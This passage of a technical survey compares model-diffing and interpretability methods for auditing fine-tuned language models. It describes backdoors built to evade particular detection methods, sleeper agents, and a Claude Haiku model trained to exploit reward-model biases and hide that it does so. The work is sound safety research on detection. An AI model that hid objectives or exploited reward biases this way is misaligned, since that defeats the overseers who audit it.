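Fine-tuning can also change a model's activations without changing its behavior. Suppose a base model's earlier layers write a concept along (1, 0), and its later layers read along the same direction, giving an output of 1. After fine-tuning, both use (0.8, 0.6) instead. The output is still 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. But the activation of a fixed latent along (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0.8, and a diff-SAE could learn a latent for the difference, (−0.2, 0.6). Even patching would be misleading, because putting the base activation into the fine-tuned model gives an output of 0.8, which would produce a KL gap between two models that behave identically.

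In real models, the latents that a fixed SAE activates can drift considerably. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied one SAE to a model throughout training and found that the overlap with the latents active at the start fell steadily to 0.716. With 32 latents active per token, this would mean that about 27 stayed the same and 5 were replaced. The SAE's reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that it had not simply stopped working. But it had failed to explain 52% of the variance from the start, so it could have missed much of what changed. The overlap also can't show whether the model's mechanisms changed.

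Besides the logical reasoning task, Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on mathematics, refusing harmful requests and using software tools. Some of the latents that changed were unrelated to the tasks and kept appearing across the fine-tunes. If a latent changes in almost any fine-tune, an auditor who finds it in a diff learns little about that particular model.

### Controls for a diffing study

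Four controls would address most of these problems. Published studies have used each of them in some form, but none described here appears to have used all four together.

| Control | What it can reveal | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compare identical models | Differences that the method creates by itself | *Delta-Crosscoder*; Delisle and Tan |
| Repeat with new seeds | Latents that depend on the starting weights | Jiralerspong and Bricken, for Llama and Qwen and in their toy model |
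| Compare with a harmless fine-tune | Latents that almost any fine-tuning would change | Vetter and colleagues, using good answers in the same field |
| Test causes on new prompts | Latents that fit only the examples used to choose them | Minder and colleagues' patching; Jiralerspong and Bricken's steering |

Repeated seeds are still necessary when one crosscoder is trained on both models. For example, Jiralerspong and Bricken's latent for Taiwan appeared in only two of five runs. If its true chance of appearing is 40%, a single run would miss it 60% of the time, and three runs would all miss it about 22% of the time.

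The harmless fine-tune should match the real one in length, format and training settings. Suppose a diff of the audited model lists 100 latents, and 90 of them also appear in a diff of the harmless version. The auditor can then start with the 10 that don't. Bricken and colleagues did something similar in stage-wise diffing. They replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary model and still found latents for words such as "HATE". But the auditor can't completely rule out the 90 shared latents, because a latent that changes in both models may change much more in one of them.

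For the causal test, the researcher should choose the latents before looking at the test prompts, and compare their effects with those of random latents that are active about as often. Minder and colleagues did choose the latents beforehand in their patching experiment. They compared them with the lower-ranked half of the same list, which is a harder test than using random latents because the lower-ranked latents also had high relative norms.

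## Do sparse dictionaries do better than simpler ways of comparing models?

In most published comparisons, sparse dictionaries do no better than simpler methods. A language model that reads two models' replies describes the differences about as well as a method based on a sparse autoencoder. Averaging activation differences over a few tokens of unrelated text is often enough to identify the subject of narrow fine-tuning. The case for dictionaries is stronger when the fine-tuning is broad, as it is for chat models, because broad fine-tuning leaves almost no trace in such an average.

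### Known concepts and unknown ones

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on whole activations, did better than classifiers that used SAE latents, especially on kinds of prompts missing from the training data. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

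This result makes sense because an SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they contain no information that the activation lacks, and they leave out whatever is in the reconstruction error. A researcher with labelled examples of harmful prompts can also train a probe to find the best direction for detecting them, while the SAE's directions were fixed before anyone chose that task.

Peng and others argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts, and the DeepMind result doesn't refute this. An auditor who has no labelled examples can't train a probe, so for model diffing, SAEs should be compared with other methods of discovery.

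### Reading the replies

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two discovery methods that need only the models' replies. Both take two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and produce hypotheses of the form "model A does this more than model B".

In the first method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies. A program groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as one hypothesis. The second method passes all the replies through a third model, called the reader, which has an SAE. The method then picks the latents that are active more often on one model's replies than on the other's, and a language model turns them into hypotheses.

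A language model then judged every hypothesis on replies to 500 new prompts. Its frequency f is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears more in one reply than in the other. Its accuracy a is the share of those prompts on which the hypothesis names the right model. Earlier work had combined the two into a single frequency difference, which works out as

f × (2a − 1)

A behaviour scores 0.10 if it appears on 10% of prompts and always in the right model. It also scores 0.10 if it appears on every prompt but in the right model only 55% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

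The two methods scored about the same on accuracy, frequency and how interesting other language models rated their hypotheses. They differed mainly in how abstract the hypotheses were.

| Models compared | Found by reading replies | Found with the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B and a version trained on risky financial advice | Harmful advice, much shorter replies, invented facts | Harmful advice framed as overconfident simplification, aggressive growth strategies |
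| Gemma 2 9B and a version trained to assume that the user is female | Invented facts, but not the assumption | Odd placement of end-of-text markers, but not the assumption |
| Two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables to organise information | More pipe and hyphen characters, more mathematical notation |

The SAE method missed that the fine-tuned Qwen model's replies were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens against 496 for the original. This may be because a latent represents what is happening at a token, and no single token shows how long the reply will be. The SAE method was better at formatting details. Kempf and colleagues confirmed the Gemini finding by counting, and the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

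Both methods missed the hidden assumption about gender because the model never expressed it in the replies. No method that reads only these replies could have found it. The scores cover only the hypotheses that each method produced, so they don't measure how many other differences it missed.

This experiment compared two ways of reading text. The SAE used activations from the model that read the replies, so it had no access to the activations of the two models being compared. The result therefore counts against using SAEs to analyse replies, but it isn't evidence about crosscoders or diff-SAEs.

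Output probabilities offer more information than replies do. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of the word "gold" at some point from 0.1% to 1%. A researcher who samples one reply from each model will probably not see the word, but can see the tenfold increase in the probabilities. *Diff Mining* (2026) collects such differences on text that may be unrelated to the fine-tuned behaviour. It then ranks the tokens that the fine-tuned model favours most, or factors the differences into recurring patterns. The paper reports that ranking finds hidden objectives where an earlier method failed, and that factoring can separate two topics when a model was fine-tuned on both. Kempf and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. They looked at the tokens where two models' predictions differed most, and found mainly differences in formatting.

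### The Activation Difference Lens

The simplest method that looks inside the models is the Activation Difference Lens, from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. The researchers run 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through both models. At the middle layer, they average the difference x′ − x separately for each of the first five token positions. This gives five vectors, and they interpret each one in three ways:

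- The logit lens applies the model's final output step directly to the vector and lists the tokens it favours.
- Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt whose pattern is to repeat each word, and records which word the model repeats.
- Steering adds the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests.

For the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope returned "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers steered the model and asked it for a joke about a barista, its answer recommended high-growth stocks.

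To measure how useful this is, they gave the results to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. They tested 33 model organisms, made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. An answer had to identify the broad subject to get a 2, and give specific details to get a higher grade.

| Agent | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
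|---|---|---|---|
| With the Lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the Lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the Lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Agents benefited far more from access to the Lens than from 50 chances to question the models. The exception was a word-guessing game in which the model hides a word. Agents without the Lens did well there because these models' responses make it clear that they are playing the game.

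The agents were much better at finding the subject of a model's training than the details. Knowing that a model was trained on cake recipes is of little use to an auditor who needs to know which false claim it learned. But the dictionary-based alternative hasn't beaten the Lens so far. *Delta-Crosscoder* only matched it on most of the model organisms tested with both.

### Why the traces may be peculiar to narrow fine-tuning

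A model trained on financial advice surprisingly has "stocks" in its activations at the start of a random web page. The researchers think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about the same subject, the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time.

One test replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along the average difference between the two models' activations with the base model's component. This made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, as expected if the average difference helps with that data. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text. The Gemma model got slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, by about as much as it did with control directions.

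The traces also weakened quickly when the training data was less uniform. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 fine-tuning documents reduced the traces substantially, and with 40,000 ordinary documents the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2. Fine-tuning then also instilled the false claims less firmly in some cases, especially in Llama 3.2 1B, so weaker learning may partly explain the fainter traces. In another test, chat fine-tuning left little or no trace.

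The researchers warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore be unrealistic stand-ins for models trained on varied data. The warning also applies to tests of dictionaries. The ten organisms in *Delta-Crosscoder* belong to the same families as these 33, so the method's success on all ten is weak evidence that it would find a behaviour hidden among the many other effects of commercial post-training.

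Averaging also removes most of any change that occurs on only a few tokens. Suppose fine-tuning adds a constant shift of length 0.1 to every activation, and a new behaviour that adds a vector of length 2 on 1 token in 1,000. The behaviour adds a vector of length only 0.002 to the average, a fiftieth of the constant shift. A diff-SAE can give the rare behaviour a latent, but it can absorb the constant shift into its constant vector b, where a researcher who looks only at the latents will miss it. The two methods can therefore complement each other, and calculating the average difference before training a diff-SAE takes very little compute.

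A backdoor is the clearest case of a conditional behaviour. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares the Lens with methods that examine the change in weights. It tests them on backdoors whose triggers the auditor doesn't know, including some designed to evade particular methods. For a backdoor that makes a model talk about whales, a method scores well if it puts "whale" at the top of its output. The paper presents this score as a way to compare methods, not to detect backdoors, because computing it requires already knowing what the backdoor makes the model do.

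### Comparing neurons

A language model already has units that an auditor can compare without training anything: the neurons in its MLPs. Each neuron adds its activation a, multiplied by a fixed output vector w, to the residual stream. Neuron 500 in the base model corresponds to neuron 500 in the fine-tuned one. The change in its contribution splits into two parts:

a′w′ − aw = (a′ − a)w + a′(w′ − w)

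The first part is a change in when the neuron is active, and the second is a change in what it writes. For example, if a neuron's output vector stays at (0, 1) while its activation goes from 0 to 2, the whole change is in the first part. This distinction is hard to make with a crosscoder when an old concept gets a new use.

Shone and Dunlap (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026) used such comparisons on models with backdoors, emergent misalignment and preferences learned from unrelated data. They report finding neurons behind the trained behaviours and building methods that help an auditor discover them from the weights. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons learned in pretraining, which agrees with the evidence from crosscoders and fixed SAEs.

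The results for known concepts again resemble DeepMind's. Neurons that Shone and Dunlap selected without labelled examples usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but worse than trained classifiers. For steering, these neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

Comparing MLP neurons doesn't capture every change between models. Fine-tuning also alters attention, which this comparison shows only indirectly. A behaviour may depend on many neurons at once, just as the sleeper agent's response depended on many similar latents.

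### Do neurons need untangling?

An auditor can interpret a neuron-by-neuron comparison of two models only if each neuron has a fairly clear meaning, and the superposition hypothesis gives reason to doubt this.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that models spread features over unrelated neurons. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, helped find one of the best-known examples, an image model that seemed to spread a car feature over several dog neurons. On re-examination, no later neuron recovered the car feature from that combination, so the network wasn't using those neurons to store it. Cammarata proposes that most neurons with apparently unrelated meanings acquired them through a series of related steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do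 it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The essay gives rough figures for Qwen3-32B, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata points out that the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as one job.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests on a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the model's experts to zero raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, because a description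 can be too broad and still pass. If a neuron responded only to chocolate, the description "food" would still separate text about chocolate from most random text.

Shone and Dunlap reach a similar conclusion in a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). They looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One Llama neuron adds "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

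*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, includes two objections to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center writes that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neither objection supports SAEs, which could face the same criticism.

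The most specific reply concerns scale. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit, a 2.9% rise in loss, to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number:

| Model | Share of neurons needed | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 37.9% | About 14,000 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 21.5% | About 286,000 |

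The larger model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer. A typical SAE describes one layer with about 100 latents, but its reconstruction often raises the loss by much more than 2.9%. inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's own test model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 8%, after counting a shared component that the original test left untouched.

These numbers are a reason not to read a whole model neuron by neuron. They matter less when comparing two models, because an auditor has to read only the neurons whose contribution changed. The two sides of the dispute could also both be right. Even if every neuron has one job, concepts can still overlap in the residual stream, because it adds up the output of many more neurons than it has dimensions. Comparing neurons avoids this problem by looking at their contributions before the model adds them together,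 while an SAE has to recover them from the sum.

### Natural Language Autoencoders

A third alternative keeps the autoencoder but replaces its dictionary with ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model. The verbalizer V receives an activation x and writes a description of it. The reconstructor R receives only this description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the following error as small as possible:

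‖x − R(V(x))‖²

The two copies first train on summaries of text, because otherwise some copies learn to communicate in gibberish. After training, the reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance.

Descriptions written by an autoencoder are easy to read but often contain false details. A description might correctly identify a text's topic as Korean historical records but name a source that the text never mentions. General themes were more reliable than specific claims, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable than those that didn't. An SAE doesn't invent sources, but a person or model labelling its latents can still describe them wrongly.

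Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model had read invented research about 52 biases of reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. It had then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because it believed that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. An auditing agent succeeded if it established that the model knew its odd habits exploited known biases.

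Agents using the natural language autoencoder could do this without access to the training data. Agents using an SAE found latents for individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the test. When agents could search the pretraining text, which contained the invented research, a simple search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

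The SAE's failure depends on its training text, since agents in earlier work succeeded with an SAE trained on text that included the invented research. This time both tools were trained only on general text. But the autoencoder had another advantage, because its two parts began as copies of the model under audit and so already contained information about the invented research. Its descriptions might have come from that information rather than from the activations. However, autoencoders trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, which suggests that the descriptions do depend on what the activation contains.

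### Does the same objection apply?

Natural language autoencoders also learn by reconstruction, so they too can miss a small part of the activation that controls the output. The method scales activations to length 1. Suppose fine-tuning adds a perpendicular vector a tenth as long. After rescaling, leaving this change out of the description adds only about 0.01 to the squared error. If the activations have a variance of 0.5, an autoencoder that explains 70% of it already has an error of 0.15, so training does little to make it describe the change.

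Some evidence suggests that the descriptions capture causes of the model's behavior. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that would end in "rabbit", the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbits to mice in the description, rebuilt the activation, and steered the model with the difference. The model changed its rhyme about half the time. In another test, the model's instructions rewarded even numbers, and a similar edit from "reward" to "penalty" made it more likely to follow a request for an odd one. These descriptions therefore captured something the model used, but the 20–40% of variance they leave out could still contain other causes.

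As with SAEs, the solution for model diffing is to work on the difference directly. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and gives the result to a verbalizer trained only on single activations. The method rescales every vector to the same length, so a small difference isn't lost beside a large activation. But this also magnifies noise, and the verbalizer still produces a description when two models differ only in ways that don't matter.

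The researchers first checked whether the verbalizer could handle arithmetic on activations. They combined activations for three words of an analogy, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and the verbalizer named the fourth word 80–87% of the time. They then tried models trained to hide a secret word, 20 for each of four original models. Descriptions of how these models differed from the originals revealed the word for most of them, and training the verbalizer further on differences improved its results on models it hadn't seen. On emergent misalignment, the method beat an approach that used only the models' replies, but it fell short of the best diffing methods.

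The most informative differences came from tokens before the user's prompt, which are the same in every conversation. Blasi Núñez and colleagues count this as an advantage, because an auditor doesn't have to guess the right question to ask. But these differences look very much like the constant shift that the Activation Difference Lens detects, so their method may have the same trouble with broad fine-tuning.

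### Choosing a method, and what it costs

The right choice depends on what the auditor already knows and how broad the fine-tuning was.

| Task | Method to try first | Main cost | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe how replies changed | A language model that compares replies | A few thousand language-model calls | Behaviour that the prompts don't bring out |
| Find the subject of narrow fine-tuning | Activation Difference Lens | Running 10,000 short texts through both models | Triggers, and the effects of broad fine-tuning |
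| Detect or steer a known concept | A probe or a steering vector | Labelled examples | Anything without labels |
| Find which MLP units changed | Neuron comparison | Describing the neurons that changed | Changes in attention |
| Form ideas about one strange reply | Natural language autoencoder | Training two large language models | Details, some of which it invents |
| List many separate changes across varied text | Diff-SAE or BatchTopK crosscoder | Running hundreds of millions of tokens through both models | Weak or rare differences |

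The methods need very different amounts of data and compute. The Lens uses 50,000 token positions per model, while Kissane and colleagues trained their crosscoder on 400 million, or 8,000 times as many. A natural language autoencoder takes even more compute. It can write almost 500 tokens about each activation, so describing every token of a 1,000-token conversation could take nearly half a million tokens. Auditors can reuse an autoencoder for several audits, since Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that it still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest one. An SAE is slower to interpret but takes very little compute to run once it is trained.

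Dictionaries have their clearest advantage in studying chat fine-tuning. The Lens finds little or nothing there, while the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B learned separate features for several reasons for refusing a request and showed which tokens activated each feature. Using a language model to compare replies could show that the chat model refuses more often, but it couldn't identify a direction to remove from the activations to test what causes the refusals.

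Anthropic's own practice has moved towards such specific questions. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has shifted away from trying to decompose models completely and towards monitoring them and tracing the causes of bad behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic still called SAEs "a valuable tool" and said that its researchers typically find conversations in which a model behaves worryingly, then use SAEs to look for the important latents in those conversations. The researchers discover the behaviour by reading what the model wrote, and the dictionary helps them explain it.
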